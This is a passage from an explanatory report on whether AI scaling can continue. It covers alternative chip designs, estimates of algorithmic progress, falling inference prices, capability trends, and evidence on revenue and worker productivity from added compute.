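I = V<sub>1</sub>G<sub>1</sub> + V<sub>2</sub>G<sub>2</sub> + … + V<sub>n</sub>G<sub>n</sub>

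For example, inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts across conductances of 3 and 2 microsiemens produce currents of 0.3 and 0.4 microamps, which add up to 0.7 microamps. An array with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can do a million multiplications at once without moving any weights.

Noise limits the precision of the result. Distinguishing 256 levels of current, the equivalent of 8 bits, requires noise below about 0.4 per cent of the full range, and 16 bits requires noise below 0.0015 per cent. Averaging four readings halves random noise, which gains one bit, so going from 8 bits to 16 this way would take 65,536 readings.

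The chip must also convert digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into numbers. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, warn that the converters, calibration and imperfect memory cells can offset the whole system's energy savings. Attention also fits these arrays badly, because much of it uses intermediate results that the chip has just calculated.

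Suppose that multiplications use 80 per cent of a system's energy and analogue arrays cut that part 100-fold. Total energy use then falls 4.8-fold, because the other 20 per cent hasn't changed. If the converters add energy use equal to 20 per cent of the original total, the total falls only about 2.5-fold. A manufacturer could truthfully claim a hundredfold improvement in multiplication while its customers' electricity use fell by 59 per cent. Xu and colleagues therefore want energy comparisons to include the power of the full platform.

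### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They store each artificial neuron's weights near it, and the neuron sends a signal, called a spike, only when its input is strong enough. If one neuron in 20 fires at a given moment, the chip does roughly a twentieth of the work it would do if they all fired. Xu and colleagues note that this advantage shrinks as more neurons fire. They consider it most reliable for sensors that are always on but rarely detect anything.

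In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Intel, tested a 370-million-parameter language model on the company's neuromorphic chip. The model's main weights can take only three values, so the chip can add, subtract or do nothing instead of multiplying by a weight. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text, so it doesn't slow down as the text grows.

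The table shows their results when the models generated text for one user, with sequences of 1,000 tokens. The Jetson is a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 370 million parameters, simplified | 41.5 | 0.41 |
| Jetson | 400 million parameters, transformer | 14.9 | 0.72 |
| Jetson | 500 million parameters, transformer | 14.0 | 0.79 |
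| H100 | 370 million parameters, simplified | 13.3 | 10.1 |

The H100 result reflects the software more than the hardware. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times a second. The H100 produced only 13 tokens per second, so memory bandwidth did not limit its speed.

The comparison with the Jetson is fairer, but the Jetson ran a different model from Loihi 2 and used 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. The Loihi 2 figures are also estimates from a preliminary version, and Abreu and colleagues say further work should improve them. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work for a larger gain on Loihi 2, of up to ten times less energy and four times the speed of small GPUs.

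Model size is a bigger obstacle. Abreu and colleagues used 32 Loihi 2 chips for their model of 370 million parameters. At that ratio, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 6,000 chips, over five times as many as Intel's largest neuromorphic system contains. Patel and Singh write that no neuromorphic chip can yet run a model as large as the leading ones.

Kudithipudi and colleagues see great potential in neuromorphic computing, but they say that programs written for one chip often don't work on another and that researchers have no widely accepted benchmarks. They don't expect a single design to suit every use.

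Independent evidence is scarce for all the alternatives. Patel and Singh collected results from eight systems that don't rely on GPUs alone, but warn that the figures aren't comparable because each used a different model, batch size or operation. None of the eight was an analogue or optical processor.

### Light, reversible circuits and quantum computers

An optical processor sends light through a mesh of tiny channels, where beams combine in proportions that depend on the weights. For a matrix with n rows and columns, it does n<sup>2</sup> multiplications but converts only n inputs into light and n outputs back into electrical signals. Each conversion therefore supports n/2 multiplications, or 5 when n is 10 and 500 when n is 1,000. This helps explain why a study cited by Patel and Singh found that optical transformers save energy mainly when the models and batches are large.

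Noise also limits the precision of optical processors, and there is no practical optical memory. If the weights don't all fit in the mesh, the processor has to keep fetching them from electronic memory, so light can speed up the multiplication without relieving the memory wall. Optical companies have had more success with connecting chips, the problem that Ma and Patterson's last proposal addresses. Patel and Singh report that Lightmatter's Passage M1000 can carry 114 terabits, or about 14 terabytes, per second.

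Reversible computing is meant to reduce the energy that circuits lose as heat. An ordinary circuit discards information. If an AND gate outputs 0, for example, nobody can tell which of three pairs of inputs it received. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so it isn't subject to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Current chips use so much more energy than this minimum that avoiding it would save little for now.

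A more immediate benefit is that the circuit can recover some of the energy in its wires by charging and discharging them slowly. For a simple circuit, the energy lost each time is roughly:

energy lost = (RC/T) · CV<sup>2</sup>

R is the resistance, C the capacitance, V the voltage and T the charging time, which must be much longer than RC. Making T ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. Ten times as many circuits could then do the same work per second with a tenth of the power, so the method saves energy by using more silicon. Nobody has shown that it works at the scale of a GPU, and the circuits would still need data from memory.

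Quantum computers are not a general replacement either. Kudithipudi and colleagues note that they have a proven theoretical advantage in factoring numbers, which matters for breaking codes. Advantages that large depend on the problem's mathematical structure. Searching an unsorted list would still take about the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer needs, and each step would probably be much slower. Loading billions of weights into a quantum computer would also take a long time.

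### Why GPUs have outlasted their rivals

Engineers have been building alternatives for decades, and few have lasted. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks, which became successful decades after researchers had most of the necessary algorithms. Ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices, and GPUs, originally developed for graphics, were much better at it. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

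The same process now favours GPUs. Hooker describes capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. If researchers avoid ideas that run badly on GPUs, chip makers have little reason to build hardware for them. The popularity of GPUs is therefore weak evidence that they are the best design. This argument doesn't show that a better design exists, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

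Software adds to the advantage of established chips. According to Patel and Singh, AMD's MI300X chip should do 1,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, more than the H100. In independent tests it reached only about 620 trillion, fewer than the H100, because AMD's software was less mature. A chip that differs more from a GPU needs even more new software. Samsung avoided some of this problem by making its processing-in-memory chips compatible with standard connections and existing AI programs.

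Manufacturing volume matters because designing a chip is expensive. Hooker cites a typical cost of $30 million to $80 million and a development time of two to three years. A design that costs $50 million adds $5,000 to the price of each chip if the company sells 10,000, but only $50 if it sells a million.

Conventional chips also improve while a company develops an alternative. Suppose a new design starts out four times as good as a conventional chip and takes three years to develop. If conventional chips double in performance every two years, the new chip is only 1.4 times as good at launch and loses its lead a year later. If they improve by 30 per cent a year, the new chip is still 1.8 times as good at launch and stays ahead for over two years. So if conventional chips do slow down, as Dettmers predicts, new designs will have a better chance of competing.

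Specialised chips are also risky because AI models change. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to text diffusion and warns that hardware designed for transformers could hold back a method that might prove better. Ma and Patterson say that diffusion would need more arithmetic, which GPUs already have in abundance. A company that builds chips mainly for memory bandwidth is betting that models will continue to write one token at a time. *Von Neumann Refuses to Die* predicts that this bet will succeed because AI agents spend much of their time writing, whereas the training runs that dominated demand from 2020 to 2024 suited GPUs.

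### What counts as a conventional computer

A GPU is still a von Neumann machine by the definition used so far, because it fetches instructions and data from a separate memory. One instruction can start many multiplications, so a GPU spends little time fetching instructions, but it still has to fetch the weights. Processing near memory also fits the definition, since it only shortens the connection between processor and memory.

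Wafer-scale chips are harder to classify. *Von Neumann Refuses to Die* treats them as an alternative to von Neumann machines, while Patel and Singh say that only neuromorphic, optical and analogue designs depart entirely from the von Neumann design. Both views are reasonable, because the wafer uses no central memory for a model that fits on it, but each of its cores works like a tiny conventional computer with 48 kilobytes of its own memory.

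The strength of the hardware-limit claim depends on what "conventional" means. If it means a processor with its main memory on separate chips, the claim has good support, because adding arithmetic circuits won't make such a machine generate text any faster for one user. But designers can move away from that layout gradually. If "conventional" covers every digital machine that stores its programs and data in memory, it includes most of the improvements in this section, so the evidence about HBM doesn't show that all such machines will stall.

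More transistors can still help, because designers can use them as memory. SRAM usually needs six transistors per bit, so storing 70 gigabytes of weights takes about 3.4 trillion transistors, roughly as many as 16 B200s contain. This is expensive, but it removes the need to fetch the weights from external memory. Moore suggested a version of this idea in 1965, when he proposed spreading memory throughout the machine.

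These steps have limits. Ma and Patterson estimate that processing near memory could provide up to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. If that became five times the bandwidth per chip, the gain would equal about six years of growth at the rate HBM has improved since 2016. Heat would still limit how much circuitry a stack could use, and adding chips would increase the delays between them.

The steps also take time. A new chip takes two to three years to develop, and Hooker cites 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials. Dettmers, writing in December 2025, expects scaling to end within one or two years. If he is right, even stacked memory may come too late to prevent a slowdown, though it could still end one later.

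## Whether falling costs and better algorithms offset diminishing returns

If better chips arrive late, AI developers can still buy more of the existing ones or find methods that need fewer operations. Even with logarithmic returns, capability rises by the same amount each year if compute grows by the same factor each year, so steady progress depends on how long compute can keep growing at that rate.

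Researchers often count better algorithms as extra compute. A training method that reaches the same result with a third of the operations is worth as much as three times the chips. They call the adjusted total effective compute, and its growth each year is:

growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

### What happens when one source slows

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply most of the figures for an example. They put 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then modelled capability as:

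capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

The variable k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family gives an estimate of 0.168 for k. The estimated rise in b is about 0.30 a year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 4.5, or 0.25, a year. The two parts add up to the observed 0.55, but this is not an independent check because b includes whatever compute does not explain.

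Of the 4.5-fold growth in compute, a factor of about 1.3 comes from cheaper operations and 3.5 from higher spending.

| Source of growth | Growth factor per year | Capability added per year | Total per year if this source stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Algorithms and data | 6 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

On these figures, progress would slow by only about 8 per cent if chips stopped offering more computing power for the money. This counts against Dettmers's argument, which treats better GPUs as the main support for scaling. His forecast is stronger if spending also stops growing, because algorithms and data alone would then add 0.30 units a year, a little over half the current rate.

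The table is based on the assumption that each source would continue unchanged if another stopped. This is doubtful for algorithms, because some of the best ones may help only when compute also grows.

### Progress on a fixed budget

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, asks what would happen if developers had the same amount of energy to spend every year. Lu separates the operations that a scaling law counts, which he calls logical compute, from the physical resources needed to carry them out:

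power × time = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here covers the chips, the number formats, the design of the model and the software that runs it. If efficiency doubles β times a year, the share of the reducible error that remains after t years is:

[1 + (2<sup>βt</sup> − 1) / (β ln 2)]<sup>−κ</sup>

The exponent κ comes from the scaling law, and Lu sets it at 0.063. The table shows the formula's results for ten years. If efficiency never improves, total compute grows only in proportion to time.

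| Doublings per year | Where the rate comes from | Reducible error left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No improvement | 86% |
| 0.5 | The pace of Moore's law | 75% |
| 0.75 | Training image-recognition models, 2012 to 2019 | 69% |
| 4.1 | The price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, 2022 to 2024 | 18% |

Lu warns that the last two rates are not comparable, because one is for the compute needed to train a model and the other is for the price of using a finished one. Nobody has shown that training efficiency can double four times a year.

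Lu's formula doesn't fully support his title. Efficiency has to keep doubling if budgets are fixed, but a developer whose budget grows 3.5-fold a year gets nearly two doublings of compute a year from the extra money alone. Lu accepts that larger clusters can provide part of the needed compute. His argument therefore matters most when spending can no longer grow. He presents no new data, so his argument can't show whether efficiency will keep doubling.

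### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the usual reference point, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold.

Part of the spread comes from statistical uncertainty. In the model behind the first table, the yearly saving is e<sup>0.30/k</sup>, so a small error in k changes the estimate a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues had enough data on only three families of models, all from Meta. The LLaMA 2 family implies a saving of about fourfold a year and the LLaMA 3.1 family about twentyfold. The researchers' central estimate is sixfold, with a full range from no saving to fiftyfold.

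Researchers also measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute that other developers need to match an existing model falls. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI.) For each level of capability, MIRI fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median estimate was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

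Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers know the goal is achievable, and they can train a smaller model on the strong model's answers, a technique called distillation. A high catch-up rate helps a company that wants a cheap copy of today's best model, but it is a weaker guide to how soon anyone will build a better one.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives estimates of algorithmic progress at single levels of capability that range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. In the comments, a critic called this spread a sign that the method was unreliable, and blamed two models whose developers had made up for poor algorithms with huge amounts of compute. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The critic also pointed out that later models are more likely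 to have been trained for the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. The author expected 20-fold progress the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. The critic made a fairly similar prediction, that by September 2026 somebody would match a recent DeepSeek model with about a thirteenth of its training compute.

Better data may explain more of these savings than better algorithms do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own view, says that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text. It also cites DistilBERT, a model distilled from BERT that kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The author guesses that the overall saving is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between twofold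 and fiftyfold, but says he might give different numbers on another day.

### Algorithms that need more compute to pay off

A new algorithm can also save a larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training transformers and an older kind of language model, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

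They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the training compute that the trend for notable AI models had reached by 2023, and estimated the total saving since 2012 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Replacing LSTMs with transformers saved 352-fold, and dividing compute better between parameters and data saved another 3.7-fold. These two changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both save more as compute grows. The other improvements they counted together saved only 2.6-fold.

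The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer makes no new discoveries and trains ever larger transformers with experts, which are parts of a model that switch on only for some tokens. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but show no improvement over time when compared with ordinary transformers, because the computing power they save stays at a constant factor of two.

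The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls it heroic to extrapolate to runs up to 100,000 times larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, which may be the larger source of savings.

Still, other work supports the idea that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a survey in which the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and the first table would understate the damage.

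However, Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. That should not have happened if all algorithmic progress depended on scale. Improvements in data explain it better.

### Cheaper for the same ability, dearer at the frontier

The savings so far concern training. Users care about what they pay for an answer, and two trends there seem to contradict each other.

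Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* how quickly the price of reaching a given test score fell. They used the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025 and the number of tokens each model used on standard tests. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics test.

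To separate the causes of the fall in prices, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. They attributed the rest of the fall to hardware and algorithms.

| Test | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition | Total fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.3 |
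| Mathematics | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The factors multiply to give the total. Competition can't keep contributing 2.5-fold a year, because providers can cut their profit margins only so far. The threefold saving from algorithms is more likely to last, although plausible values range from about 1.4-fold to 8-fold. On a test of software engineering, there was too little data to show that the price had fallen at all.

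Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. The best models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. If the price of a fixed amount of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the record score costs ten times as much as before. About half of the improvement over time on the science questions was associated with higher spending per question, compared with much less on the other two tests.

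The price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. But a reasoning model may use many more tokens to answer the same question, so the cost per answer may not have fallen as much.

It is not clear whether the price of a completed task has kept falling since. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) calculated an index of this price from April 2025 to July 2026. Its central estimate is a rise, but the margin of error is so wide that the data "cannot distinguish a rise from a fall". The main problem is that the index had to use token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month. The result neither confirms nor refutes the fall that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found.

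### What happened to the cost of ARC-AGI-1

The largest fall in price was on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the visual puzzle test. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, its most expensive setting solved about 88 per cent of the puzzles at roughly $3,000 each, a figure that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also cite. ARC Prize later raised its estimate to about $4,500. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per puzzle, a result that ARC Prize verified. From the revised estimate, the price fell more than 8,000-fold while the score rose.

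The two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI never sold that version of o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost, while the Gemini figure is based on the price Google charges, which may be above or below its costs. The o3 setting also used an extreme amount of compute, so a comparison that starts from it will show a larger fall than one that starts from a typical model. Developers also had more time to prepare later models for this type of puzzle, which researchers had known since 2019.

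The average falls of 5-fold to 12-fold a year are therefore a better guide to what a buyer can expect. Even so, machines could solve such puzzles affordably within two years of the o3 result, which shows how quickly a high cost at the frontier can fall.

### What agents cost

Ord expects the cost of inference to remain a burden because users pay it with every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of any given capability falls so fast. If an improvement makes each answer ten times as expensive and prices then fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, the same answer returns to its old price within 12 to 17 months. By then, though, users may want a newer model that costs ten times as much again. The burden therefore persists for people who always need the best model, but not for those who can wait a year or so.

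Ord has also asked whether AI agents become more expensive for each hour of human work that they replace. A rising cost per task does not answer this, because agents have been taking on longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this cause from using more compute on tasks of the same length. An agent that needs $2 of compute for a two-hour task and $20 for a twenty-hour task costs $1 per hour of human work in both cases, whereas needing $20 for the two-hour task would raise that to $10.

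In another post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their ability (those they succeed at half the time) for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer.

If that is right, cost is not yet what stops agents from replacing people. But the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's could rise quickly. If an agent's cost rose with the square of the task's length, while a person's rose in proportion to the length, each doubling of length would double the ratio, and five doublings would take it from 3 per cent to 96 per cent. The 3 per cent also leaves out the cost of having a person check the work, which matters a great deal when half the attempts fail.

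### The record since Dettmers's forecast

Dettmers expected scaling to end between late 2026 and late 2027, so in early October 2026 nobody can yet say his forecast has failed, but one can already ask whether progress has begun to slow.

Epoch AI uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a score of 167 for that OpenAI model, released in September 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025. The gain of about 16 points a year is slightly above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the period since September 2024, so the index shows no slowdown so far.

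The method uses no information about dates or compute, so nothing in it forces the index to rise in a straight line. But its units affect what a straight line means. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Each unit of capability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e<sup>α</sup>, much as Elo points multiply the odds of winning at chess. When the index rises steadily, the odds therefore rise exponentially.

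The index also reduces many abilities to one number. Anthropic's models do better on a coding test than the method predicts, and worse on one that uses images. The index ignores price and speed, so a model can score higher by using more computation for each answer. It also depends on tests that developers may train for.

Changes in the trend are hard to read. In the historical data, progress seemed to almost double in speed in April 2024. But when Ho, Denain and colleagues ran the same test on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. Evidence of a slowdown would deserve the same caution.

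METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, has risen faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's results therefore show that horizons kept growing into the spring of 2026, but its tests are now too short to show whether they are still growing at the same rate.

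Both records fit logarithmic returns, because the index has risen in a roughly straight line while compute grew exponentially. They also fit continued progress, because the index's rise has not slowed. The index therefore supports neither the claim that returns are not diminishing nor the claim that diminishing returns will prevent further progress.

The same history looks more impressive when measured by time horizon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR's finding that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year, and cites an estimate that better software accounts for 46 per cent of that growth and more compute for the rest. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute was about 0.7, so ten times the compute would make the tasks about five times as long.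 That return is still sublinear, but far better than the elasticity of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for prediction error.

These records are better evidence about Dettmers's view of progress than about his view of hardware. If training compute has hardly grown while the index kept rising, then scaling in his sense may already have slowed, with better data, better algorithms and longer reasoning making up for it. That would support his view of scaling but weaken his conclusion that AI will soon stop improving much.

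### How long the inputs can keep growing

Rising spending accounts for the largest part of the growth in compute, and it can't keep rising at its past rate. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, which Tom's Hardware reported as 77 per cent more than the year before. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of the current output of the American economy. Even that growth is much slower than the 3.5-fold yearly growth in the example. Developers can make up the difference for a while by devoting a larger share of their computers to training, but the share would have to double every year.

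If spending on training grew by only 77 per cent a year and chips kept improving by 30 per cent a year, compute would grow 2.3-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. In the model of Ho, Denain and colleagues, compute would then add 0.14 units of capability a year instead of 0.25. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, total progress would slow by about a fifth. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute's contribution, the slowdown would be about 45 per cent. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from how much algorithmic progress depends on scale.

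A complete stop in compute growth would have a larger effect. Capability would rise by 0.30 units a year if algorithms kept improving at their current pace. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that each 0.19-unit rise corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the doubling time would lengthen from about four months to between seven and eight. The estimate that software accounts for 46 per cent of horizon growth gives a similar doubling time of a little over nine months. Agents would still improve faster than most technologies do, but after three years they would be handling tasks about a sixteenth as long as they would on the current trend.

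The electricity supply will also be hard to expand at the old rate. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists Colossus 2, which serves Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and chips double their efficiency every three years, the power needed grows about 3.6-fold a year. If a training run filled Colossus 2 today, its successor in 2029 would need about 43 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of average electricity use in the United States. Developers could spread the run over several sites or let it run for longer, but at this growth rate either would help for only a few years.

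Epoch AI earlier estimated that training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations could be feasible by 2030, which allows more time than Dettmers does. The largest runs of late 2024 were about a thousandth of that size. If their size grows 4.5-fold a year, developers would reach the estimated limit around the middle of 2029.

Memory may run short sooner for people who use AI than for those who train it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that a shortage is probably near if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts. It predicts that frontier models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. It also predicts that these smaller models will quickly match today's best, so users need not end up with less capable AI than they have now.

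The number of agents that the available memory can support depends heavily on the model. A report summarised on Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. A shortage would therefore push developers to save memory, much as Lu predicts.

Improving algorithms also takes growing inputs. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and pools four estimates of algorithmic progress into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. On these figures, each doubling of research effort has slightly more than doubled efficiency. Companies can't multiply their staff by 2.4 every year for long, so algorithmic progress should eventually slow unless AI systems take over much of the research.

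Tadepalli models whether falling costs and better algorithms could offset diminishing returns enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in compute or staff. For this to happen, AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks while needing ever less compute to do them. The share of tasks it can do seems to be growing fast enough. Efficiency is close to the borderline. Its return is 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52, and anything above 1 is enough. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, progress accelerated in 49 per cent of cases.

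He warns against reading that as a probability. The model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models. If the advantages of the best algorithms appear only in large training runs, a shortage of compute would hold back automated researchers as it does human ones. Dettmers rejects self-improvement for a similar reason, but he treats the question as settled when the data are too uncertain to settle it.

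## What added computing power has bought in revenue and output

Higher test scores and cheaper answers matter to the wider economy only if people produce more with them. For years, economists found little evidence that earlier computers had such an effect. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) quotes him because the same doubt has returned with AI.

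### The productivity paradox

Productivity usually means output per hour of work. In the United States it grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, but by only about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, when businesses were buying computers in large numbers. Economists call this mismatch the productivity paradox.

From 1995 to about 2004, productivity growth returned to nearly 3 per cent a year. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s, counting both businesses' use of computers and faster progress in making them. Computers had raised productivity growth after a delay, but it then fell back to roughly its earlier rate, even though chips kept improving.

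Even in the best years, computing power grew many times faster than output. The production function that Thompson and colleagues use helps to explain why. Economists usually estimate γ, the exponent on computing capital, from the share of national income that computers earn. Suppose that share is 2 per cent and computing capital grows by 35 per cent a year, which is close to the American figures for the late 1990s. Each year, output is then multiplied by:

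1.35<sup>0.02</sup> = 1.006

Computers therefore add about 0.6 per cent a year to output, which is a large contribution when productivity grows by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. This growth is exponential, but doubling output this way would take about 115 years and require computing capital to double 50 times.

Computers' share of income could rise if businesses found enough new uses for them as they got cheaper. But if the price of computing falls by a quarter and businesses buy a third more, they spend the same as before.

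### OpenAI's revenue and computing capacity

OpenAI claims a far better return on its own computers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". She gave the figures in the first two columns below.

| Year | Capacity in gigawatts | Annualised revenue in billions of dollars | Revenue per gigawatt in billions of dollars |
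|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over 20 | about 10.5 |

The elasticity of revenue with respect to capacity is:

ln(20/2) / ln(1.9/0.2) = 1.02

Returns therefore look almost exactly proportionate. But Friar rounded her figures heavily. Her 0.2 gigawatts of capacity could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and with similar rounding in the other figures, the true elasticity could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.3. Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* printed the same figures, but both took them from Friar, so neither independently confirms them.

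Measuring capacity in gigawatts also leaves out gains in chip efficiency. Nvidia's chips have been doubling their operations per joule about every three years. If OpenAI's whole stock of chips improved at that rate, its capacity in operations per second grew about 15-fold, and the elasticity drops to 0.85.

None of this shows that the added capacity caused the added revenue. OpenAI buys capacity when it expects customers, so growing demand could explain the rise in both. Friar writes that the company commits capital "against real demand signals" and that revenue pays for the next round of compute. She believes that more compute would have brought in customers and money faster in those years. This is plausible if OpenAI was limiting how much its customers could use, but she gives no evidence. A good test would check whether revenue fell short after a change in capacity unrelated to demand,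 such as a construction delay at a data centre.

Even if capacity did cause the revenue, it could have done so by allowing more people to use the same model, in which case we would learn little from it about the return on training a better one. Friar doesn't separate the capacity used for serving models from the capacity used for training them.

A gigawatt could probably do much more useful work in 2025 than in 2023, because the price of reaching a given test score had been falling several-fold a year. OpenAI still earned about $10 billion per gigawatt. Much of the efficiency gain must therefore have gone to users, as lower prices, free use or longer answers.

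Revenue also isn't profit, and Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI was still spending more than it earned. If revenue grows in proportion to computing power but each gigawatt costs more than it brings in, losses grow in proportion too.

### Giving workers better models at random

An experiment can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of serving more users. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two such experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), he recruited 300 professional translators, who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. He randomly assigned each of them one of 13 language models or no AI. They did a first task without help and then five more, which took about ten minutes each. Three experienced translators graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned a bonus.

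In a second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) used the same design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks were longer and included revising a report on investment in Greece, analysing a statistical test and making presentation slides. A good grade raised their pay from $15 to $30 a task.

| Effect of ten times the training compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
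|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | about 6% less, not statistically significant |
| Grade out of 7 | 0.25 higher | no clear change |
| Elasticity of tasks completed per minute | 0.06 | 0.03 |

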